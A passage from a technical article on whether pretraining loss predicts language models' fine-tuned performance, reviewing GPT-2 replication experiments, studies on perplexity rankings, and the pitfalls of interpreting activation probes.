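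Thomas's program should have returned to the weights from just before the validation loss rose, but it had stored a reference to the current weights instead of a copy, so it used the weights from one pass too late. It also measured validation loss on only five batches of examples. When Thomas fixed both faults and ran everything again, the order of two models reversed. They had losses of 3.419 and 3.420 and differed in whether their attention layers included bias terms, which are learned constants. The first model's score went from 19.3 to 18.1, and the second's went from 14.7 to 20.7. The original scores could have led readers to conclude that bias terms made a difference of four or five points. The two faults may not fully explain the change, because Thomas suspects that he had also given the second model the wrong fine-tuning settings the first time.

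Repeated runs also weaken the evidence that near-identical models can score very differently after fine-tuning. In the earlier round, Thomas had two pairs of models trained on the same text with the same settings. In each pair, one model trained on eight processors at once and the other on a single processor that added up its updates in turn. The first pair had losses of 3.538 and 3.578 and scored 18.7 and 11.9. The second had losses of 3.684 and 3.692 and scored 13.4 and 17.1. Thomas guessed that the worse model in each pair had ended pretraining in an unlucky place. In the latest round, the second pair effectively tied at 13.7 and 14.1, and the first pair's gap shrank from 6.7 points to 3.0. With only 110 test instructions, a three-point gap could easily be chance. If the scores of individual answers had a standard deviation of 30, the standard error of their average would be nearly three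 points.

### What else differs between the models

Even a reliable gap would not show that loss is a poor measure of what a model has learned, because GPT-2 small differs from Thomas's models in several other ways. The most important is the training text. OpenAI built WebText from pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes, while FineWeb is a general crawl of the web. Thomas's test text also comes from FineWeb, so only his models were tested on the kind of text they had trained on. GPT-2 small might well have the lower loss on text that gave neither side an advantage, which would be consistent with its higher score.

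Other results support the idea that the training text matters. Thomas trained two models on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of the most educational pages in FineWeb. They had the highest losses of all 18 models, 4.135 and 4.167, but their scores of 17.4 and 17.6 matched that of the model with a loss of 3.419. An independent copy of GPT-2 small shows a similar pattern. This 124-million-parameter model, which submarat describes in *gpt2 small fineweb edu 10b* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, was also trained on FineWeb-Edu. It beats GPT-2 on two tests of school science and does about as well on common sense, but is worse at predicting stories and encyclopedia articles.

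The result is more surprising because Thomas's models are larger than GPT-2 small, with 163 million parameters compared with 124 million. GPT-2 uses the same table of numbers to read tokens in and to score possible next tokens, a method called weight tying. Thomas's models use a separate table for each, which accounts for nearly all of the 39 million extra parameters. When he tried weight tying, it made the loss much worse.

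Fine-tuning length does not explain the gap. Validation loss began to rise after only two passes through the Alpaca examples for OpenAI's models, and after three to seven for Thomas's. When he gave every model four passes, GPT-2 small scored 25.7 and his best model 15.1. With seven passes, the scores were 24.9 and 16.9.

Thomas also considered dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's activations at each training step. He set the idea aside at first because his one recent model pretrained with dropout had come 15th out of 16. After the bug fix the same model came eighth, which weakens that evidence, though the model still scored almost four points less than its counterpart without dropout. In the fourth part of the series, Thomas returns to dropout, this time in fine-tuning. He had always fine-tuned each model with the dropout setting from its pretraining, but other researchers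 use dropout in fine-tuning to avoid overfitting a small set of examples.

### Weights with equal loss and different prospects

Thomas's own explanation is that pretraining left the weights of OpenAI's models closer to a good solution for fine-tuning. Pretraining and fine-tuning each have a loss surface over the same weights, and two models can be equally low on the pretraining surface while one is much nearer to a low point on the fine-tuning surface. OpenAI's models reached their best Alpaca loss in fewer passes, as we would expect if they had started closer. Thomas calls this explanation hand-wavy, and it doesn't explain why some low points on the pretraining surface are closer to a good fine-tuning solution than others.

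Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, trained networks on artificial text. They generated the text from models with known probabilities, including a random grammar, so they could calculate its entropy and tell when a network had reached the lowest possible loss. The networks had from 2 million to 730 million parameters, and most learned to fill in missing words, as BERT does. The researchers then tested each network on a later task, such as identifying a part of a sentence's grammatical structure, by fine-tuning it or training a linear classifier on its activations.

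Networks that had reached the minimum loss performed differently on the later tasks. Accuracy on these tasks kept rising when training continued after the loss had levelled off, and larger networks beat smaller ones with almost the same loss. Liu and colleagues also trained some networks with an extra objective designed to hurt performance on the later tasks, and these did worse than other networks with the same loss.

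A model can have lower loss and still do worse after fine-tuning because the loss depends only on the probabilities it outputs, while fine-tuning also depends on its internal representations. Liu and colleagues give an extreme example, a network whose internal representation of a sentence is the list of correct probabilities for the missing word. This network would have the lowest possible loss. But a linear classifier did worse with that list than with the activations of an ordinary trained network, which had evidently kept other information about the sentence.

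Liu and colleagues explain why training favours the better networks by the flatness of the loss around the final weights. If we change every weight at the minimum by a small random amount with variance σ², then

average rise in loss ≈ ½ × σ² × trace of the Hessian

The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and its trace is the sum of the curvatures along each weight. A small trace means that the weights lie in a flat region. Each training step uses a small random batch of text. Even when a network's probabilities are exactly right, the words in a batch vary at random, so each batch still changes the weights slightly. Liu and colleagues prove that these random changes move the weights towards flatter parts of the minimum. Among their networks with equal loss, the flatter ones did better on the later tasks. They also prove, for a simple language of matched brackets, that the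 flattest network learns the most useful features.

This evidence applies directly only to networks at the minimum loss, which Liu and colleagues say takes too much computation to reach on real text. Thomas's models kept improving when he doubled their training. Measuring how flat the loss is around his weights and OpenAI's would show whether the explanation extends to them.

Longer pretraining can also make fine-tuning worse. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) compares versions of OLMo-1B, which has about a billion parameters. After the same instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% lower on several standard benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. According to the paper, long pretraining makes the weights more sensitive to any change, so fine-tuning damages more of what the model has learned. In both papers' accounts,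 a model adapts better when small changes to its weights do little harm. But longer training helped Liu and colleagues' networks and hurt OLMo-1B.

GPT-2 small doesn't fit the second view well. If Thomas's estimates are right, OpenAI trained it on about 3,400 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, which is more per parameter than the longer-trained version of OLMo-1B received. Yet it did best among models of its size in his test.

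### Fifty models of one size

Thomas compared a handful of models on one test. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) studied the same question in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, using 50 versions of a one-billion-parameter model, each trained on 100 billion tokens. They fine-tuned every version on three kinds of task: common-sense reasoning, answering questions with the help of a retrieved document, and answering questions from memory. For each of the 1,225 pairs of versions, they checked whether the one with lower perplexity before fine-tuning also did better afterwards.

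The model with lower perplexity scored higher after fine-tuning in only 33% of pairs on common sense, 38% with retrieved documents and 35% from memory, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Noise in the scores can't explain this, because it moves the figure towards 50%. Something that varied among the 50 models must have raised both their perplexity and their scores after fine-tuning.

The published settings suggest that the training objective is one possible explanation. Zeng and colleagues used seven objectives. Some consisted of predicting the next token, while others involved filling gaps in a passage, which earlier work had found useful for fine-tuning. A model trained to fill gaps is at a disadvantage on ordinary perplexity, which measures next-token prediction. Of the 50 models, the one with the worst perplexity was trained only on filling gaps, and it had the highest score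 on common sense.

The learning rate also matters. Five models were trained on the same text, using only next-token prediction, with learning rates that differed by up to a factor of ten. As the rate increased, loss rose slightly, by a total of about 0.02 nats, while scores with retrieved documents improved from 47.3 to 48.4. Larger steps make training noisier, so this result would fit Liu and colleagues' account of flatness, though the experiment does not test it.

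Differences in training text also made it harder to compare models by perplexity. Six next-token models had the same learning rate but different mixtures of web pages, code, books and other sources. The model with lower perplexity scored higher on common sense in only five of their 15 pairs. However, the common-sense scores all lay between 70.2 and 71.7, so some of these pairs may be ties.

In two pairs of models, both models have identical results to the last digit, though their training text should differ. Another model scores 0.15 on answering questions from memory, where the others score 35 to 39. These oddities affect too few pairs to change the overall result.

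A behavioural probe predicted which pretrained model would do better after fine-tuning more accurately than perplexity did. Zeng and colleagues gave each model a prompt containing five solved questions, each with a retrieved document, and then a new question of the same kind. The model that did better on this probe was also better after fine-tuning in 70 to 77% of pairs. Similar probes of common sense and memory identified the better model in only 44 to 57% of pairs. A classifier that combined all the indicators was right in 73 to 75% of pairs, but it was close to guessing on the fifth of pairs whose final scores were most alike.

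### When lower loss does predict better results

Other studies find a much closer link between loss and performance. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues compared models of different sizes trained on different amounts of data, and found that those with the same pretraining loss did about equally well on later tasks. On some tasks, every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell below a threshold specific to the task. This suggests that a small model with a low enough loss should have the same abilities as a large one, which conflicts with Liu and colleagues' finding that larger networks did better at equal loss.

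Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, come closer to Thomas's procedure. They suspected that benchmarks disagree about which model is best partly because some models saw more benchmark-like material during training. To even this out, they fine-tuned 61 models on training questions from each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. The models had between 70 million and 14 billion parameters and included GPT-2 small. The researchers measured perplexity, as bits per byte, on Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and web questions written in 2025, after every model in the study had been released.

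They compared rankings by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without fine-tuning, the average τ between perplexity and the benchmarks was 0.48, so the two rankings agreed on about 74% of pairs. After fine-tuning, the average τ was 0.74, which means they agreed on 87% of pairs. On the same scale, Zeng and colleagues' results are between −0.34 and −0.24.

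The most relevant result for a developer concerns perplexity before fine-tuning, since Thomas and Zeng and colleagues measured that. Among models fresh from pretraining, this perplexity predicted the ranking after fine-tuning with an average τ of 0.78. Among models already tuned to follow instructions, τ was only 0.51. Zhang and colleagues explain that instruction tuning tends to improve benchmark scores while making models worse at predicting ordinary text.

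### Why the results differ

The range of models compared explains much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues' largest model has 200 times as many parameters as their smallest, and a 14-billion-parameter model usually beats a 70-million-parameter one on both perplexity and tasks. They found that a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores after fine-tuning, and that it rose with pretraining compute. Zeng and colleagues removed that factor by fixing model size and the number of training tokens, so their models differed only in training method and text. The gap in Thomas's comparison of GPT-2 small with the 3.419 model is also small, at 0.08 nats. Even a τ of 0.78 leaves about 11% of pairs in the wrong order, and close pairs like this one are the most likely to be misordered.

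Which model looks better can also depend on the text used to measure the loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) used results from an earlier study to compare models trained on the corpus C4 with models trained on another corpus, RedPajama. They plotted scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, against perplexity. When they measured perplexity on C4, the two groups followed the same curve. When they measured it on text in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 appeared to do much better on HellaSwag at any given perplexity. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text used to measure perplexity reversed which training corpus looked better.

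Both measurements are correct. A model that has read a lot of code will predict code well, but this reveals little about how it handles everyday scenes. Any test text favours models trained on similar text, so no choice of test text is neutral when comparing models trained on different corpora. Comparing models trained on the same corpus avoids this problem, and Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which perplexity tracked average benchmark performance well for such models.

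Thomas's results show the same division. He trained 14 of his 16 models on FineWeb and the other two on FineWeb-Edu. Among the FineWeb models, the one with lower loss had the higher score in 71 of 91 pairs (78%). This held for only nine of the 29 pairs that included a FineWeb-Edu model. Loss was a reasonable guide to scores among models trained on the same kind of text, but misleading when the training text differed. Comparisons with GPT-2 small are of the latter kind, because it was trained on WebText.

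The relationship also depends on the task. Lourie and colleagues examined the 46 tasks in the earlier study and looked for a predictable curve, such as

task score = a × exp(c × perplexity) + b

with a, b and c fitted to the data. Only 18 tasks (39%) improved smoothly enough to fit one. On the others, the scores fell as the models improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend. Details of the test can matter as much as the skill. A common-sense test rose and fell in one study, which used fewer answer choices, and improved smoothly in another.

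Some trends don't appear because the models' losses span too narrow a range. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, loss and score showed no relationship in one group of models but did in another with a wider spread of losses. A developer choosing among similar models is usually comparing losses within a narrow range. Du and colleagues' finding may therefore hold across large differences in loss but be of little help when models differ by only a hundredth of a nat.

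### Weighting the loss by token

Instead of abandoning the loss, researchers can change how they average it. The ordinary loss counts every token equally, although a given task may depend on only some kinds of token. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) proposes giving each token a weight that reflects its importance to a particular ability:

weighted loss = Σ weight of token × loss on token

Models A and B from the opening examples both had an average loss of 3.01 nats, but A could copy and knew few facts, while B knew facts and could barely copy. To choose the better model for factual questions, we could give half of the total weight to factual tokens, 1% to copied tokens and the rest to ordinary ones. Model A would then have a weighted loss of 4.73 and model B 1.79, so B would rank first. For copying, we would need different weights. The paper reports that weighted losses predicted benchmark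 performance considerably better than the plain average did.

The token weights are hard to find. In the example, we already knew which tokens stated facts. For a skill such as following instructions, nobody can list the tokens that matter, so researchers have to infer the weights from models whose task scores they already know. They therefore still need a behavioural probe at the start, and weights that suit one group of models may not suit models trained on other text.

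Reweighting the loss also cannot detect every difference that matters for fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues' minimum-loss networks all gave each token its correct probability, so their losses would be equal under any weights, but the networks still differed on later tasks.

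## Classifiers trained on a model's activations

Differences like those between Liu and colleagues' minimum-loss networks are in the activations, so an average of output errors cannot show them. Activation probes test for these differences directly, but their accuracy is easy to misinterpret.

### Training a probe

Suppose we want to know whether a model keeps track of parts of speech. We run it on sentences in which people have already marked each word as a noun, a verb and so on, and save the vector of activations that one layer produces at each word. Leaving the model's weights alone, we then train a separate classifier to predict the mark from the vector. The simplest kind is linear. For each possible label it computes

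score of label = w · h + b

where h is the vector, and w and b are numbers the classifier learns for that label. It picks the label with the highest score. Finally, we test it on sentences it did not train on.

High accuracy shows that a classifier of this kind can extract the labels from these activations, but not that the model uses that information. Low accuracy, as with the biography probes, is weaker evidence that the information is missing, since more examples or another layer might have given higher accuracy.

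### Random labels as a control

To measure how much a classifier can do by itself, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on labels that mean nothing. They used activations from ELMo, a language model built from LSTM layers, and a set of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task they drew a tag at random for every word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. The only way to predict such a label is to recognise the word and memorise its tag. They then compared the same probe on both tasks:

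selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

Hewitt and Liang's linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, a gap, or selectivity, of 26.0 percentage points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The larger probe's accuracy on real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the probe can memorise random tags almost as well as it predicts real ones. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units lowered its accuracy on random tags to 80.6% and on real tags by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual way of restraining a probe, did not help.

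Ranking layers by selectivity can also reverse their order by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps a probe that memorises. Comparing two models by probe accuracy could be misleading for the same reason.

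*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the baseline for probes. It treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, and low selectivity as inconclusive. The caution about low selectivity is justified, because a probe can memorise a random tag only if the activations reveal which word it belongs to. A high score on the control task may therefore reflect the activations as much as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports an example, a probe that works by prompting the model. It scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity it would have been the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had found the opposite.

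Selectivity, a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on random labels, can mislead. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes on 25 models with 110 million to 8 billion parameters to predict a word's grammatical form, such as past tense, and its base form, such as "walk" for "walked". For grammatical form, accuracy was around 90% or more in most cases and selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6. For the base form, accuracy in the early layers was 80 to 100%, but selectivity was close to zero. Li and Subramani conclude that surface correlations mostly drive the high accuracy on base forms. However, a word's base form depends almost entirely on how the word is written, and so does a random label attached to each written word. Both tasks amount to looking up a word, so we would expect selectivity near zero even if the layer encoded every word perfectly.

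### Properties that the training task does not need

Even a selective probe may find information that the model does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence implies another, using only the 69,652 MNLI pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help with the task. They then trained a probe to predict the tense of other sentences from the networks' activations.

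When one LSTM network was trained on pairs in which tense could not matter, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the same network was trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs, in which tense could matter, the probe was right 82.9% of the time. The probe's accuracy therefore did not show whether tense was useful for the network's training task.

Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues began with random vectors instead, a similar probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. In artificial tasks, probes detected properties with accuracy well above chance even when those properties varied at random with respect to the task. All of these networks were small classifiers. A language model has to predict every kind of word, so nearly any property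 of a sentence might be useful to it somewhere, and researchers cannot simply filter its training text to make a property useless.

### Removing the property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) instead remove the property from a finished model's activations and test whether its predictions get worse. They train a linear classifier to predict the property from BERT's last layer, then delete the directions it relies on from every vector. They repeat this on the edited vectors, training a new classifier each time, until a classifier's accuracy is within about a percentage point of what always guessing the most common label would give. BERT's output layer then predicts words from the edited vectors.

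Deleting directions does some harm whatever they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also delete the same number of random directions. The table gives results for predicting words hidden from BERT, the task it was trained on. Before any edit, BERT predicted 57 to 58% of them correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always naming the commonest label | Words predicted, property removed | Words predicted, random directions removed |
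|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 84.4% | 31.8% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 90.7% | 86.1% | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5% | 59.3% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 71.2% | 11.4% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The probe identified phrase starts about as accurately as parts of speech. Removing part-of-speech information lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 24 points, while removing information about phrase starts lowered it by less than one. When the words were visible to BERT, removing information about phrase starts improved accuracy very slightly. Across the six properties in that setting, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with how much removing a property worsened BERT's predictions.

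The method fails for grammatical relations, shown in the last row. Removing them required deleting so many directions that nothing useful remained, and deleting random directions did equal damage. The method also removes only what a linear classifier can find. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last, so their result for phrase starts applies only to the last step of BERT's computation.

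### Probes that fit and then fail

A probe can also fail to classify new examples. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained probes on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, too large to count as small models. The 12 tasks included giving a country's capital and a verb's past tense. Each probe had a hidden layer of 1,024 units, and Nadaf tested it on inputs that were not in its training set. A prediction counted as right if the answer was among the probe's ten highest-scoring tokens. Of the 591 probes that were right on at least 95% of their training examples, 426 were right on fewer than 10% of the new ones, and the other 165 were right on at least half.

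These numbers are a good reason to ignore a probe's accuracy on its training data, but they don't show that the activations lacked the answers. Each task had only 60 to 95 inputs, and in tasks such as capitals nearly every input has a different answer. If Peru is in the test set, "Lima" never appears among the training labels, so the probe can't learn when to produce it. In the untuned Gemma-2 model, Nadaf's probe got none of the new capitals right at any layer. But when Nadaf applied the model's output layer to the activations, the right capital was among the top ten tokens in 93% of cases at the best layer.

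The colour task had the opposite problem. Probes identified the colour of a new object correctly 82 to 88% of the time in all six models, but control probes, trained on answers shuffled between objects, scored 88 to 99%. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could put them all in its top ten without using the activations. Selectivity exposed these six false positives, but it could not have confirmed a true positive, because a control probe that scores 99% leaves the real probe almost no room to do better.

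Nadaf's main finding concerns steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Steering made the untuned Llama model name capitals correctly up to 88% of the time, although applying the model's output layer to its unsteered activations gave the right answer in at most 5.6% of cases at any layer. Those activations came from bare prompts, on which the model averaged only 8% correct, compared with 84% when the prompt included five solved examples. The model had evidently stored the capitals but was not retrieving them for the bare prompts, so a probe of those activations could easily miss them.

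### A detector for memorised text

The measures of memorisation that disagreed in the canary experiments all relied on a model's outputs. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) instead looked for memorised text in the activations of models as small as Pythia-70M. They collected passages that a model assigns high probability, such as the MIT software licence, and wrote a paraphrase of each in the same style. The licence's "Permission is hereby granted" became "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions". Because a probe could separate a single pair by its words alone, they trained a linear probe on all the pairs but one, tested it on the remaining pair, and repeated this for every pair.

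Even with this design, a probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to memory. Rupa and Andy therefore ran the same test on two sets of paraphrases, neither of which the model had memorised. Random guessing would score 0.5. In the middle layers, their probe scored about 0.7 in GPT-2 Medium and about 0.8 in Mistral-7B, a larger model, so even an accuracy of 0.8 might have nothing to do with memorisation. Rupa and Andy subtract this baseline from the probe's accuracy on memorised text. Averaged over layers, the difference was 0.32 in the Pythia model with 70 million parameters, 0.28 at 160 million, 0.33 at 410 million and 0.27 at 1 billion.

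Some of the gap is still not memorisation. A copy of Pythia-70M with random weights, which cannot have memorised anything, had an average gap of 0.19, more than half of the trained model's 0.32. This presumably reflects a consistent difference between the original texts and the paraphrases. The strongest evidence of memorisation is in the trained model's fourth layer, where the gap reached 0.64. The untrained network's gap was largest in the first layer, at 0.33, and had disappeared by the last. These figures come from only seven texts, but a test with 30 passages confirmed to be in the training data gave a peak gap of 0.41.

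Rupa and Andy chose the seven texts for their high probability, so it was already clear from the loss on each passage that the model had memorised it. The probe is more useful for checking whether a passage remains in the model after it has been trained to stop reciting it. Four published methods for this kind of training changed Pythia-70M's outputs by very different amounts, but the probe's accuracy at the last layer fell little or not at all.

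Deleting the probe's direction did not stop recitation either. When Rupa and Andy deleted it at the fourth layer, the gap there fell from 0.64 to 0.16, but the log-probability of the memorised texts fell by at most 0.116 nats per token. Part of the gap had returned two layers later, so later layers had rebuilt some of what the edit removed. Their result illustrates the subtitle of *Refit the Probe* (2026), "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

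Rupa and Andy also warn that a low probe score doesn't prove that information has been erased. After they trained Pythia-70M to suppress the probe's signal, a newly trained probe had 0% accuracy on held-out texts at the last layer, but reversing its answers would give 100%. They therefore report the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy. This correction also raises the scores of useless probes. With shuffled labels, the best corrected score across five layers reached 0.929 in about one run in 20.

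### Lost or only unexpressed

When a model fails a test, a probe may help to show whether the information is gone or the model can't express it. Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026), in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, faced this question after compressing Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open model with 752 million parameters. They restricted the weights in its linear layers to −1, 0 or +1 times a scaling factor, over 72.4 million tokens of further training. The compressed model scored 22.97% on MMLU and chose "A" for 98.6% of the questions, which could have been a fault in how it produced answer letters.

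Malik and colleagues trained a linear probe on 8,000 practice questions to predict the correct option from the final layer's activations, then tested it on all 14,042 MMLU questions. The probe scored 43.76% on the original model and 26.19% on the compressed model after some instruction fine-tuning. They conclude that the specialist knowledge is largely absent from the compressed model's representation, not just hidden by a faulty output.

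The probe extracted even less from the compressed model than its accuracy suggests. The first option is correct for 22.95% of MMLU questions, so at least one of the other three must be correct for about 25.7% or more. A classifier that always chose that option would score within half a percentage point of the probe. The probe succeeded on the original model, so it was not too weak for the task in general. This is strong evidence that a linear classifier can no longer read the answer from the compressed model's final layer.

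The compressed model's failure on the probe is much weaker evidence that the facts have left the weights. On the original model, the probe scored almost the same as the model's own answers (44.72%), so it was probably reading an answer the model had worked out. A compressed model that still held the facts, but could no longer match them to lettered options, would fail the same probe. The biography experiments showed that a model can store a fact without it being readable where a probe looks. Malik and colleagues tested one kind of probe on one layer. They also tested both models on SciQ, a set of easier science questions, which they scored by the probability of each answer's text. The compressed model still got 54.7% right, against 66.0% for the original, so some factual knowledge had survived.

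Malik and colleagues also note that they tried only one amount of recovery training. They used 72.4 million tokens, about one for every ten parameters, and more might have restored some of the lost accuracy. Held-out loss had already revealed the damage, since the compressed model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 3.1 times the original's, a difference of 1.1 nats. The probe showed that the drop in the compressed model's MMLU score was not only a failure to choose the right letter. Malik and colleagues could check whether facts remained in the weights by fine-tuning both models on half of a set of facts and testing them on the rest, as Allen-Zhu and Li did.

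### Information that the outputs do not yet show

Early in training, activations can contain information that a model's predictions do not yet reflect. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies the readout, the last matrix in a language model. It has one row of weights per vocabulary token, and a token's score is the dot product of its row and the final activations. Training changes both the activations and the rows, so a better prediction could come from either.

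He and colleagues distinguish what Pythia models encode from what they output. In one task the prompt is a phrase such as "The keys to the cabinet", and the model should score "are" higher than "is". At each of 32 checkpoints, the researchers trained a linear probe on the final activations to predict whether the subject was singular or plural, and compared its accuracy with that of the model's verb choices. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the probe was nearly perfect by step 512, when the model's choices were still at chance. A probe given only the words of the prompt stayed near chance. The pattern was similar in the 1-billion-parameter model.

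He and colleagues also combined the activations from one checkpoint with the readout from another. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, the readout from step 1,000 lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's loss by 1.50 nats on activations from step 256, and by 0.15 nats on those from step 512. For ordinary prediction, the readout was lagging behind the activations. But a slow readout can't fully explain the results on verbs, because in the larger model at step 512, even the best readout from any other intermediate checkpoint scored no better than chance. The information was present in a form that none of these readouts could use, so the activations still had to change.

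Some studies, such as that of Baherwani and colleagues, date when a model learned a skill by its first correct output. In Pythia, the readout changes most between about steps 512 and 1,600, so a date in that period may partly reflect when the readout improved.

To test whether how fast the readout learns sets the timing, He and colleagues trained four models of 31 million parameters, once each. All four started from the same weights and trained on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's training data in the same order. Three differed only in the readout's learning rate, which was 0.25, 1 or 4 times the normal rate. The fourth had the normal rate but a warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises, of 715 steps instead of 1,430.

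After 0.27 billion tokens, the first 3% of training, the run with the fastest readout had a validation loss 1.20 nats below the normal run and 2.08 below the slowest. By the end, all four losses were within 0.06 nats of one another, so comparing the settings early would have greatly overstated the final difference. Halving the warm-up did not change when the readout developed.

The probe in these small runs predicted how common the next token would be, and He and colleagues compared its accuracy with the model's own on the same classes. The slower the readout, the further the model's accuracy lagged behind the probe's at first. The lag disappeared by step 1,024 in three runs and by step 2,048 in the slowest. The runs had similar final losses, but they don't show that models with similar losses can differ in skill, because the gap He and colleagues measured had closed long before training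 ended. They did not use the four models to test agreement or any other specific skill.

The final losses were also less similar than the comparison makes them seem. The gap of 0.06 nats is about seven times the typical difference between two seeds in the earlier examples, but one run per setting is too few to tell how much of it came from the readout's learning rate. The readout made up about 42% of the parameters in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so its learning rate may matter less in larger models.
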